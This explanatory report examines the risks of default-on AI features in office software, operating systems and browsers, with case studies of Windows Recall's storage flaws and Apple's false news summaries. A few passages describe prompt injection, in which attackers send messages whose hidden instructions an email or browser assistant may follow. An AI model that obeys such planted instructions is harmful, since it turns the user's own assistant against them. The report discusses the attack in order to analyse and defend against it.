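# Risks of shipping AI models as default features of office software, operating systems and browsers

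## What changes when an AI model arrives as a default

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now come built into ordinary software. Microsoft puts them in Word, Outlook and Windows, Google in Gmail, Search and the Chrome browser, and Apple in the iPhone and the Mac. Some of these features are opt-in and stay off until someone turns them on, while others are default-on and run unless someone turns them off. Spell-checkers and spam filters have long been on by default, and few people object. A language model differs from these tools because it reads whole documents, composes new text, sometimes acts on the user's behalf, and can fail in ways its makers did not foresee.

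Shipping an AI model as a default raises four questions. Can a vendor still release a feature gradually if it plans to turn it on for everyone? How soon will anyone notice when the model fails? Has a person who never touched the setting consented to it? Who is accountable for a failure when one company trained the model and another delivered it to users?

### From a chatbot to an installed feature

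People who use a stand-alone chatbot have sought it out, and the model works from what they type, paste or upload. An assistant built into a browser or an office suite has access to far more information from the start. In *We’re expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K*, Dsilva (2026) writes that Google's browser assistant can compare information across several tabs, draft email in Gmail, schedule meetings in Calendar and remember context from earlier conversations. On Microsoft's January earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), chief executive Satya Nadella said that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office work, reasons over people's roles, files, communications and history within their organisation's security boundary.

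This access makes the assistant useful, since nobody has to paste in the relevant email. It also means that a fault can expose material the user never chose to show to a model, and that a stranger can get text to the model by sending the user a message. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI model in content it reads, depends on outsiders being able to supply such text.

Default-on features differ in how much they do without being asked. Gemini in Chrome runs only when the user clicks its icon, as Google (2026) explained to administrators in March. AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results, appear automatically. If a feature requires a click, a fault in it affects only the people who click.

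The installed base sets the upper limit on exposure. Microsoft reported over 450 million paid commercial Microsoft 365 seats in January 2026, and a billion Windows 11 users. It gave no new seat total in July, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) estimates roughly 464 million by extending the reported growth rate. Gmail has 3 billion users, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reported in May that 13 of the company's products had more than a billion users each, and that five of those had more than 3 billion. Chrome is one of the 13, according to Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each*. Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January, and its April results (Apple, 2026) announced a new record but gave no number. These figures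 variously count licences, users and devices, so they are not directly comparable. Many people own two or three Apple devices, and not every user or device qualifies for the AI features.

The other difference is how quickly a default can reach people. The ChatGPT app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, according to an estimate from the market research firm Sensor Tower cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The Gemini app reached a billion about three months later. SiliconANGLE notes that many of its users came because Google had built Gemini into products they already had, not because they chose to install it. Google has not published its definition of a monthly user. Features inside an existing product can reach even more people. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported 900 million monthly users for the Gemini app and more than 2.5 billion for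 AI Overviews.

Rolling out an AI model to people who already have the software takes weeks. Google told administrators that Gemini in Chrome might take more than 15 days to appear. People can also start using the model quickly. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that the time between a customer deploying Copilot and over 80 percent of its staff using it monthly had fallen from months to days within a year.

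### The chain from developer to user

A default AI feature involves up to four parties: the model developer, the distributor, an administrator and the user. The developer trains and tests the model, and the distributor builds it into a product and delivers it. Google does both for Gemini in Gmail, whereas Microsoft offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own. In an organisation, an administrator controls the tenant (the organisation's account in the cloud office suite) and chooses settings for everyone in it. Home users have no administrator and can change only the settings the distributor provides.

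The distributor sees the most because it receives telemetry, the usage and error data that software sends back to its vendor. It also controls the feature flags, which are remote switches that can turn a feature on or off for chosen users without a new installation.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results; prompts and outputs only where its contract with the distributor allows | The supply of the model, if the model runs on the developer's own servers |
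| Distributor | Telemetry and complaints from all users; which model answered | The feature for any group of users, and the model behind it |
| Administrator | Audit logs and usage reports for one tenant | The feature for the tenant or part of it, where the distributor offers a setting |
| User | Their own requests and the answers | Their own use of the feature, where the distributor and the administrator leave them the choice |

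Google switched on Gemini in Chrome for Workspace, its office suite, except where administrators had already disabled the Gemini app or the Chrome setting for Gemini. Administrators could turn it off for a whole domain, an organisational unit or a group, but this helps only an organisation whose administrator read the notice and had a view on whether to use the feature. Small firms often leave such decisions to the reseller that sold them the software. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) describes one such case, in which Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default for small-business Copilot licences from December 1, and resellers could stop it by setting the spending limit to zero.

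When an AI feature fails, no one in the chain from developer to user sees the whole failure. The user who notices a wrong answer usually cannot tell which model wrote it, and the developer who could correct the model may never see the email that caused the error. Some contracts require zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store prompts and outputs. This protects the customer's secrets but leaves the developer with no record to investigate. Each party also has a plausible excuse. The developer can say it never saw the data, the distributor that it relied on someone else's model, and the administrator that the feature was already on.

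European data law sorts the same companies by what they do with personal data. The controller decides why and how the data is used, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. A subprocessor is a company the processor hires to help handle that data. If a hospital keeps its email in a cloud office suite, the hospital is the controller of what patients write to it, the suite's vendor is its processor, and an outside developer whose model summarises those messages for the vendor is normally a subprocessor. With a private Gmail account, there is no employer between the user and Google, so Google is the controller. Each role applies to a particular use of data, so a vendor can be the processor of a customer's email and the controller of telemetry it collects for its own purposes.

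### Releasing a feature gradually, and releasing a capability gradually

Software companies usually release new features in a staged rollout, so that faults appear while few people are exposed. Employees get the feature first, then volunteers, then perhaps one percent of customers, then ten. At each step, engineers compare telemetry from people with and without the feature. If crashes or complaints rise, they turn the feature off with a feature flag. Microsoft also runs release channels, which let organisations choose how early they receive updates. Google Workspace has a Rapid Release track and a Scheduled Release track, and the scheduled one normally gives cautious organisations extra time. But Google began rolling out Gemini in Chrome on both tracks on the same day, March 10, 2026.

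The method works best for faults that are recorded automatically, such as crashes. A summary that reverses the meaning of an email generates the same telemetry as a correct one, so the vendor learns of the error only if a reader compares the summary with the original and complains.

Staging a feature limits how many people have it, but not what the model behind it can do. To limit capability, AI laboratories developed a separate practice of releasing weaker versions of a model first, and the best-known early case is GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model, which could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, in February 2019. It withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) straight away, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full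 1.5 billion in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version as soon as it was released, and OpenAI could not take the files back. The staged release gave researchers nine months to study the smaller models before the full one came out.

Laboratories in 2026 tend to keep their strongest models on servers that they or a partner control, and to give some customers access before others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. Microsoft, which also trains models, said in July that Project Perception, its system that uses teams of AI agents to simulate attacks on a customer's defences, was still in private preview. Companies can revoke this kind of access, but OpenAI could not revoke access to GPT-2 once it had published the model's weights.

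In an installed product, a distributor can release a feature in stages without doing the same for the model behind it. Suppose a distributor rolls out a button that summarises documents over three months, until everyone has it, and then connects the button to a newer model. The button looks the same as before, but every user receives the new model's abilities and new faults at once unless the distributor also stages the change of model.

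Microsoft has built its products so that the underlying model can be changed. Nadella told investors in July that "every model is substitutable", and that in Excel the company's own MAI-Code-1-Flash matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks at much lower cost. Millward reports that by October, 90 percent of Copilot queries ran in an auto mode that picks a model for each task. Nadella says this protects against outages and dependence on one supplier, and it probably does. But it also makes faults harder to trace, because two colleagues who press the same button may get answers from different models, and a test of one model covers only part of the traffic.

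### How many uses it takes to find a rare failure

Some simple arithmetic shows what a trial can and cannot reveal. Suppose that a model fails badly once in 100,000 uses, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that a trial of *n* uses will show at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*. For 10,000 uses this comes to about 10 percent, so nine such trials in ten would end with a clean record. A 95 percent chance of seeing the failure takes about 300,000 uses. (As a rule of thumb, divide three by the failure rate.)

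A failure that occurs once in every 100,000 uses would happen about 1,000 times a day at 100 million daily uses. Microsoft reported that Purview, its compliance tool, audited 24 billion Copilot interactions in the last quarter of 2025, or about 260 million a day. At that volume, the same failure would happen about 2,600 times a day.

The calculations so far assume that someone recognises and reports every failure. If users report only one failure in 100, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses produces one report per ten million uses on average, and the trial needs about 30 million uses for a 95 percent chance of at least one report. A product with 100 million uses a day reaches that number in about seven hours, but a first stage that covers one percent of those uses takes 30 days. One complaint is rarely conclusive. If engineers investigate only after five similar complaints, the requirement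 rises to about 92 million uses, which takes three months at one percent.

Releasing the feature in stages does little to reduce the number of people who suffer the failure before the first report. On average 100 people do, whether that takes an afternoon or a month. Staging helps afterwards, while the vendor investigates. Over three days, another 3,000 failures would occur at full scale, compared with about 30 at the one percent stage. The vendor loses most of that benefit if it hurries through the stages, but waiting for the evidence means holding back a finished product for weeks.

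Real failures also cluster, which the formula doesn't account for. If a fault affects only messages in a language that makes up one percent of use, the failure rate among speakers of that language is one in 1,000. A trial of any length among speakers of other languages would miss the fault.

Accidents occur at roughly the same rate in a representative trial as after launch, but a trial without attackers gives no estimate of how often attacks will succeed. Attackers choose when to begin, and a pilot with a few thousand volunteers offers them little to steal. Once the same assistant reads the mail of several hundred million office workers, attackers have reason to spend months looking for a message whose instructions the model will follow. Successful attacks may also come in a burst, since an attacker who finds such a message can send it to everyone with the same software. Vendors hire testers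 to play the attacker before launch, which partly makes up for the lack of real attacks, but the testers have a deadline, and real attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is in use.

### How strongly defaults steer choices

Exposure also depends on how many people leave the feature on. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that preselecting an option had an average effect of *d* = 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Here *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and by a common convention 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. According to the researchers' summary for Columbia Business School, people given two options choose the preselected one 27 percent more often on average.

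Effects varied widely around the average. Most of the studies found a positive effect, several found none that was statistically significant, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults worked better in consumer settings than in environmental ones, and better where people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. Such factors explain rather little of the variation, according to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), which notes that the meta-analysis's I², the share of variation between studies not due to chance, was 98 percent. Adding study characteristics, domain and theoretical factors reduced the variance by only 6.7 percent.

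*The Limits of Defaults* proposes decision time as a missing factor and tests it in four experiments, including a preregistered one with a nationally representative sample. Short decision times increased the pull of the default, which had a trivial advantage or none when decision times were longer.

These studies did not test AI features in software, so their effect sizes do not apply directly. Defaults very likely influence software users in the same direction, and users may be even more likely to keep them. A person filling in a form at least sees the question, but a software user may not open the settings page for years.

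The amounts companies pay for default placement also suggest that users tend to keep defaults. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to have its search engine set as the default, according to Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*. US district judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google's deals with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers had unlawfully locked up the key channels of distribution, according to the California Lawyers Association. Because the deals also shut out rivals, the price may overstate the value of users' inertia alone.

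Uptake of an assistant that customers have to choose and pay for can lag far behind that of a default, which reaches the installed base in weeks. Directions on Microsoft (2026) calculates that by July 2026 roughly seven percent of Microsoft 365's commercial customers had a paid Copilot licence. Price must explain a good part of that low uptake, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of defaults themselves.

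### Whether keeping a default counts as consent

A vendor can point out that most people leave the feature on, but whether they have agreed to it is disputed. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the economist and legal scholar who popularized defaults as a public policy tool, argue that some default is unavoidable and that people remain free if they can easily change it. On their view, the vendor owes users an easy-to-find off switch, and not using it is a choice like any other. European data law is stricter and does not count silence or pre-ticked boxes as consent, although a company may have other lawful grounds for using the data.

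In *The Limits of Defaults*, the default effect largely disappeared when people had more time to decide. This suggests that much of the effect comes from haste rather than from people considering the default and being content with it. The finding by Jachimowicz and colleagues about recommendations gives more support to the vendors' position, since someone who trusts Google's or Microsoft's judgement has a reason to keep the setting. But that reason depends on the company's advice being impartial, and a company that reports its AI usage to investors every quarter has an interest in people keeping the feature on.

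How strongly leaving a feature on suggests agreement therefore depends largely on whether the person knew they had a choice. The vendor has fair evidence of agreement if the person saw a screen with "on" and "off" at equal size and left the feature on, but almost none if a summary appeared in their inbox overnight.

At work, an administrator often decides for the whole organisation whether the AI model is turned on, and an employee who objects may have no way to turn it off. People who don't use the product have even less say. For example, a Gmail user's assistant may read and summarise an incoming email, and the sender has no setting to prevent it.

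## Windows Recall: from default-on to opt-in

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024 as a selling point of its Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. Recall saves a picture of the screen every few seconds, and the user can search these snapshots. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* compared this to a photographic memory and gave June 18 as the launch date for Recall and the computers.

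Recall uses small models that run on the PC, rather than a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of the day). They extract the text from each snapshot and convert text and images into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for similar content. Recall converts a search for "red barn" in the same way and returns the snapshots with the closest vectors. SecurityWeek reports that Recall takes a snapshot every five seconds, which would allow up to 5,760 in an eight-hour day.

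Microsoft called Recall optional but planned to ship it turned on by default. *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature* (Meyer, 2024) reports that buyers would see the option while setting up the computer, but anyone who did not click through to Recall's settings would automatically authorise it to save snapshots of the screen. Microsoft said in its defence that the snapshots never left the machine, and that an attacker would need to get hold of the device, unlock it and sign in. The company also warned that Recall would not hide passwords or account numbers that appeared on the screen.

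### What researchers found before the launch

In late May the security researcher Kevin Beaumont disputed that defence in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. He had run Recall on a PC without the AI chip and found that it stored the extracted text in readable form in a database among the user's own files. Windows encrypts the disk, which protects the data if someone steals a laptop that is switched off. Once the owner logs in, however, Windows decrypts files for whatever programs the owner runs, including any malware.

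Criminals already use programs called infostealers to collect saved passwords from thousands of PCs at a time. Beaumont tried one on his own Recall data. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the program had already taken the data. Several days of activity took up only about 90 kilobytes, so an attacker could copy months of it in seconds. Beaumont also said he could read the database from another account on the same PC, and that it kept emails and chat messages after the user had deleted them.

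Alexander Hagenah, an executive at the Swiss stock exchange operator SIX, published a tool in June 2024 that extracted everything Recall had saved. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) quotes his summary, "nothing encrypted, no rocket science needed," but misdates the tool to April 2025.

### The withdrawal and Microsoft's reasons

On June 7, eleven days before the launch, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised stronger encryption and a sign-in before viewing. On June 13 it removed Recall from the launch. Microsoft said it would release the feature first to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, "in the coming weeks", but the test began more than five months later.

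Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) gives the company's reasons for both decisions. The company said it had heard "a clear signal" that it could make the choice easier and improve the safeguards, and wanted the Insiders' expertise to ensure that Recall met its quality and security standards. It also cited its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to put security first. Microsoft named no researcher and admitted no flaw. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, was more direct that autumn, telling SecurityWeek that engineers had rewritten the security model to reduce the risk of malware attacking the store of screenshots, the risk Beaumont had described.

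### The redesign, part by part

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) set out the new design in September.

Recall now stays off unless the user turns it on during setup. The default is stricter on computers that an organisation manages, where Windows disables and removes the feature, according to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*. An administrator can allow Recall but cannot start saving snapshots on an employee's behalf.

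Recall now encrypts each snapshot with its own key. A security chip protects the keys, and only code inside an enclave can use them. The enclave is an area of memory that the rest of Windows cannot read, even with administrator rights. Microsoft also encrypts the vectors, because someone could infer private information from them. With these changes, the database is no longer readable without the keys, and other accounts can no longer access it.

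Users must enrol their face or fingerprint to set up Recall and must confirm their identity again to search it. Permission expires after a time, and Recall limits the rate of requests. Someone who sits down at an unlocked PC can no longer browse the owner's history without this check. A PIN still works as a fallback after setup, so the protection is weaker against a partner or relative who knows it. Eva Galperin, a security specialist, had warned of the danger of domestic abuse within two days of Recall's announcement.

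Recall now has a filter, on by default, that tries to avoid storing snapshots containing passwords, national ID numbers or card numbers. The original policy was to hide nothing. Microsoft claims only that the filter "helps reduce" such captures. Recall also skips private browsing in supported browsers, and users can exclude other apps and websites.

People who do not trust a setting to keep Recall off can remove it from Windows entirely. Under the June plan, they could only stop it from saving snapshots.

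Microsoft said its attack team had spent months reviewing and testing the design, and that an outside security firm had reviewed it separately.

### The Insider test, the release and later findings

The Recall test opened on November 22, 2024 for PCs with Qualcomm chips. It expanded to AMD and Intel PCs on December 6, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). Petri's *Windows Recall and ‘Click to Do’ Preview Now Available on Copilot+ PCs* reported that testers had to opt in and that Recall's models downloaded in the background after the update.

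Microsoft made Recall generally available on April 25, 2025, but still labelled it a preview. Microsoft's *Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows* (2025) describes a phased rollout in which Windows asks for permission at setup and checks the choice again when the user first opens Recall. A year later, GeekWire reported that fewer than 10 percent of Windows 11 PCs could run it. Hardware requirements and the opt-in therefore limited exposure far more than the phased rollout did.

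The filter did not work reliably. In December 2024 the technology site Tom's Hardware typed card details into a plain text editor and a Social Security number into a loan form, and Recall saved both, but it skipped the payment pages of two online shops. The Register found in August 2025, after the general release, that the filter still missed some card numbers and passwords. Such a filter has to recognise sensitive text from its form or surroundings, so it can miss a password saved in a note without the word "password" beside it.

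The storage held up better when Hagenah tested the redesign in 2026. He called the enclave "rock solid", according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim*. But he objected that Recall then passes decrypted snapshots to an ordinary program that displays them. Malware already running under the user's account could wait for the user to sign in and then read what that program received. Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on March 6, and the company answered that it was not a bug, according to Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions*.

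Thurrott sides with Microsoft, arguing that any program a signed-in user runs can access whatever that user can. Windows generally works this way, including for email and documents. But Microsoft had said in September 2024 that the new design restricted malware trying to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, and Hagenah showed that malware could still do so. Recall also gathers in one place material that would otherwise be scattered across many programs or already deleted. The redesign made this material considerably harder to steal but did not reduce what a successful thief would get.

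The University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned in April 2025 that Recall posed "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges" and strongly urged its administrators to disable the feature.

### The people on the other side of the screen

The opt-in gives a choice to the owner of the PC but not to the people who write to them. In May 2024, data protection lawyer Daniel Tozer asked in the BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots* whether people who appear in a video call or a photo would get any say. After Recall became opt-in, Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch welcomed the changes in the group's *Microsoft tool taking constant screenshots a “threat to privacy”* (2025), but warned that Recall could store the messages of anyone its users dealt with, including messages set to disappear.

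BBC's *Microsoft rolls out AI screenshot tool dubbed 'privacy nightmare'* (2025) notes that anyone who receives a message can already take a screenshot of it. Recall saves everything that stays on the screen long enough, without the recipient deciding to capture a particular message as they would with a manual screenshot. The recipient may not realise that Recall has kept a message the sender set to vanish. The sender, who always had to trust the recipient, now also has to rely on the recipient's settings and the security of their PC.

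European data law may not help such a sender much. Tozer assumed that Microsoft would need a lawful basis for recording personal information. Beaumont, who is not a lawyer, expected the organisations using Recall to be responsible, because the processing happens on their own devices and Microsoft never receives the snapshots. The law exempts purely personal and household activity, so someone whose messages end up in a friend's Recall may have nobody to hold to account.

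Regulators questioned Microsoft but did not settle this point. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Irish Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the EU, both contacted the company within two days of the announcement. By the 2025 relaunch, the ICO had said that it expected better transparency and no use of the data for new purposes, and that it "does not grant prior approval for any products or services". EU users got the release later than others.

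Other software makers blocked Recall themselves. Schneier on Security's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* covers the best-known case. In May 2025, the encrypted messaging app Signal began marking its window on Windows 11 as copy-protected, as streaming services do with films, so that Recall would skip it. The block is on by default, but users can turn it off, and some may need to because it can interfere with screen readers. In July, Brave made its browser report every tab to Windows as private browsing to block Recall, and the ad blocker AdGuard added its own block.

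Signal and Brave both relied on exceptions that Microsoft had made for other purposes. Signal's default protects the sender in a way no consent screen could, because it takes effect on the recipient's PC without the recipient having to think of it. Office documents had no equivalent until April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) told administrators that they could stop Recall from capturing content their organisation had labelled sensitive. That protection is off by default, so clients and colleagues benefit only if an administrator sets it up.

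### Whether outside critics did the work of a staged rollout

The timing suggests that published criticism led Microsoft to change Recall. Within about two weeks of Beaumont's post, Microsoft had turned Recall off by default, promised to encrypt its index and cancelled the broad release. Each change addressed a published complaint. Microsoft had also skipped what it describes as its usual practice of collecting feedback from Insiders before releasing a feature to everyone.

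A staged rollout, however, would probably not have found the storage flaw. Microsoft had already completed one stage, in which its employees used Recall before the announcement. The company's account of that test covers how useful people found the feature and which apps they chose to exclude. A larger group of ordinary users would have reported little about storage, because stealing a database causes no crash and the victim notices nothing. A feature flag could have stopped new snapshots but could not have recovered stolen ones. Beaumont found the flaw by examining the files as an attacker would, which is the job of a security review. Anyone could see the problem with the default from the setup screen, without a trial.

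The critics therefore mainly took the place of a security review and a second opinion on consent. The Insider stage exposed the filter's failures on realistic documents, as a trial should, but Microsoft released Recall four months later without fully fixing them.

The outside check also depended on two circumstances that a vendor can easily remove. Microsoft announced Recall 29 days before the launch, and the code ran on the researcher's own machine, where he could examine it. If Recall had arrived unannounced in a Windows update, the same findings would have come after it had already saved people's histories to disk. An assistant that runs on a company's servers is harder to check, because outsiders can test its answers but cannot inspect how the company stores their data.

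Recall provides little evidence about failures of the model itself, because its models read and index but do not write summaries or act for the user. Microsoft supplied both the models and the product, so no second company could share the blame. The problems of consent and stored data apply to any assistant that keeps a record of what its user sees, whatever the size of the model. Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* reported that OpenAI released a similar feature for the Mac in August 2026.

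Microsoft has begun testing a narrower design called Project Pantheon. It does not record the screen automatically and lets people search only material they have chosen to save, according to *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026). A friend's message could still end up in it, but only if the user saved it.

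## Apple's news summaries: an error that outsiders found

The model behind Apple's notification summaries writes new text, unlike Recall's models. In late 2024 and early 2025, iPhones displayed false headlines it had written under the names of the BBC and the New York Times. The summaries are part of Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that Apple began adding to its newer iPhones, iPads and Macs in October 2024. When several alerts arrive from one app, the phone stacks them and shows a single line with the gist of each. The Independent's *Apple says it will update iPhone feature* notes that Apple mostly marketed the feature for busy group chats, but it covered all kinds of apps, including news.

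### How a true headline becomes a false one

A language model with about three billion parameters writes the summaries on the phone. Apple explains in its July 2024 technical report that the model summarised well in general but did not keep strictly to the format designers had specified for emails, messages and notifications. Engineers therefore trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the phone loads on top of the model for one task. They had Apple's larger server model write example summaries, then discarded roughly nine in ten using automatic filters, some of which checked whether a summary followed from the original text.

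On November 21, 2024, an iPhone condensed three New York Times alerts into one line, according to a screenshot that the BBC later reproduced: "Netanyahu arrested; Jussie Smollett's conviction overturned; Matt Gaetz withdraws from consideration." The first alert was about the International Criminal Court issuing an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, who had not been arrested.

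The summary left out the word "warrant", so it reported an arrest when one had only been authorised and might never happen. The clipped style probably contributed, since each of the other two items reports a completed event in a few words and "Netanyahu arrested" fits the same pattern. The model also had very little text to work from, because it receives only the alert and never the article, as Gadget Hacks' *Apple's notification summaries make a controversial comeback* points out. A full article would normally mention the warrant several times, whereas editors have already cut a headline to the words it needs, so almost any further cut removes meaning.

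Research on longer texts fits this explanation. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) checked 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles, made with Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser, and found them largely faithful to the originals. But the browsers use different models from Apple's, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to length.

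Compression does not explain every error. BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two from the same day in January 2025. One summary turned Littler's semi-final win into the championship, the same kind of loss as the missing "warrant". The other turned a story that appears to have been about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian tennis player, into "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the model had probably learned his name in training.

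Each summary appeared under the news outlet's own name and logo, with only a small symbol marking it as a summary. A false summary often appeared beside accurate ones, which made it easier to believe.

### From launch to suspension and back

Apple released the summaries with iOS 18.1 on October 28, 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *Apple Intelligence*. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, posted the Netanyahu screenshot in November. Apple nevertheless extended Apple Intelligence to the UK on December 11. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom group, said the feature failed less than 48 hours later, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. British users of the BBC News app saw the line "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, was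 alive and in custody.

The BBC complained that week and got no response until January. After the Littler and Nadal errors of January 3, Apple promised an update that would show more clearly when text was a summary. The BBC was not satisfied and said that some summaries "completely contradict" its reporting, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts*. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler then reported a false summary of his own paper's news.

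On January 16, 2025, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3. This was 80 days after launch, 56 days after the Netanyahu summary and about five weeks after the BBC's complaint. Kowatek's *With iOS 18.3, Apple Intelligence is now on by default* (2025) dates the public release to late January, so most users waited another week and a half. Because Apple delivered the suspension as a software update, a phone still running iOS 18.2 presumably kept summarising news until its owner installed the new version. With a feature flag, Apple could have stopped the summaries on every connected phone at about the same time.

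iOS 18.3 put other apps' summaries in italics and let users turn them off from the lock screen, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*. News summaries came back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and reached the public that September. The new version adds a footer, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and shows a warning in red when a user turns on news summaries, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*.

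### What was on by default

Press reports from the time seem to disagree about whether users had to opt in to the summaries. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* calls them opt-in, while MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* calls them enabled by default. Both descriptions make sense because Apple Intelligence as a whole and the summaries had separate switches.

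| Version | Apple Intelligence | Notification summaries |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 18.1 and 18.2 (October and December 2024) | Opt-in | On, including for news, once the user had turned on Apple Intelligence |
| iOS 18.3 (January 2025) | Default-on for supported devices | Unavailable for news and entertainment; a separate switch for other apps |
| iOS 26 (September 2025) | Default-on for supported devices | A choice for each of three groups of apps, with a warning for news |

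People who saw the false headlines had therefore opted in to Apple Intelligence, but not specifically to having a model rewrite the news. The update that suspended news summaries also switched Apple Intelligence on automatically for new users and people upgrading, according to Apple's release notes, quoted in MacTrast's *macOS Sequoia 15.3, iOS 18.3, and iPadOS 18.3 Updates*. It is less clear whether those phones also began summarising other alerts at once. MacRumors describes users activating the summaries in Settings, which suggests a separate step.

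Apple also told users in the iOS 18.3 settings that news summaries would "automatically appear when available", according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*. Under that wording, a user's choice in January 2025 would have applied to a feature that Apple had not yet fixed. Apple asked again in the iOS 26 test version, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. Users had to enable or disable summaries separately for news and entertainment, for communication and social apps, and for everything else. Gadget Hacks relays a conflicting report that news summaries came on automatically with Apple Intelligence. If the choice screen appeared as Ars Technica described it, it is much better evidence of consent than the 2024 arrangement, because it names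 the kind of content and the risk.

### Why Apple could not see the errors

Apple keeps no log of what its summaries contain. An earlier version of Apple's privacy page used them as an example of work that on-device models do without data leaving the phone. People whose alerts include messages from a doctor or a bank have good reason to want this privacy. But without a log, Apple could not sample BBC summaries and compare them with the originals. After the complaint, it could not look up how many people had received the Mangione line or send them a correction. Moving the work to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system, would not have created a log either, because that system does not retain requests.

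Apple does receive device analytics from users who agree to share them. Its current privacy page describes these data as aggregated trends, including trends about the content that Apple Intelligence processes. They could help engineers improve the model, but they would not reveal an individual false headline.

The BBC could not see the summaries either. It sent out a correct alert and received no data back from the phone. Each phone also generated its own summary from whichever alerts had accumulated, so a newsroom could not reliably reproduce an error that a reader reported. The BBC could not independently verify the Netanyahu screenshot.

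The public knows of these errors because someone noticed an odd line, took a screenshot and shared it. People are more likely to do this for mistakes about famous people and would seldom do it for a false summary of a local court case, so the few known cases are a poor guide to the error rate.

Apple's channel for complaints is a button called Report a Concern. According to Apple's support page, the current version works only while the summary is on the screen. The user picks a category and can add a description. *Report a Concern & Privacy* says Apple also collects the device model, system version and language, and in some cases the version of the AI model. Users can remove any content they do not want to send. A complete report should give an engineer enough information to study one error.

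Apple cannot calculate an error rate from the reports, because it does not know how many wrong summaries went unnoticed. Someone who glances at the lock screen, reads a false summary saying that Netanyahu has been arrested, and puts the phone away has used the feature as intended and sees nothing to report. A publisher can use the report button only if the false summary appears on an employee's phone. Apple has not disclosed how many reports it received, so it may have known about the problem before the BBC complained.

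### What Apple and outside auditors measured

Apple tested 750 responses for each type of summary before launch (Apple, 2024). According to the technical report, specially trained Apple employees rated 74.9 percent of notification summaries good and 10.0 percent poor. A summary counted as poor if it failed on any of five criteria, including readability and format, so the share with false statements was probably lower. Even so, a problem that affects one summary in ten is common enough to show up in a small trial. Apple released the summaries even though it acknowledged that they "occasionally remove important nuance".

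Outside auditors got easier access to the on-device model in 2025, when Apple (2025) opened it to app developers. The nonprofit AI Forensics used that access to test the model for social bias in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026). It wrote four versions of each of 200 news stories, changing only the main character's ethnicity, and had the model summarise each version ten times. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the 8,000 summaries mentioned ethnicity for 53 percent of White characters, 64 percent of Black characters, 86 percent of Hispanic characters and 89 percent of Asian characters.

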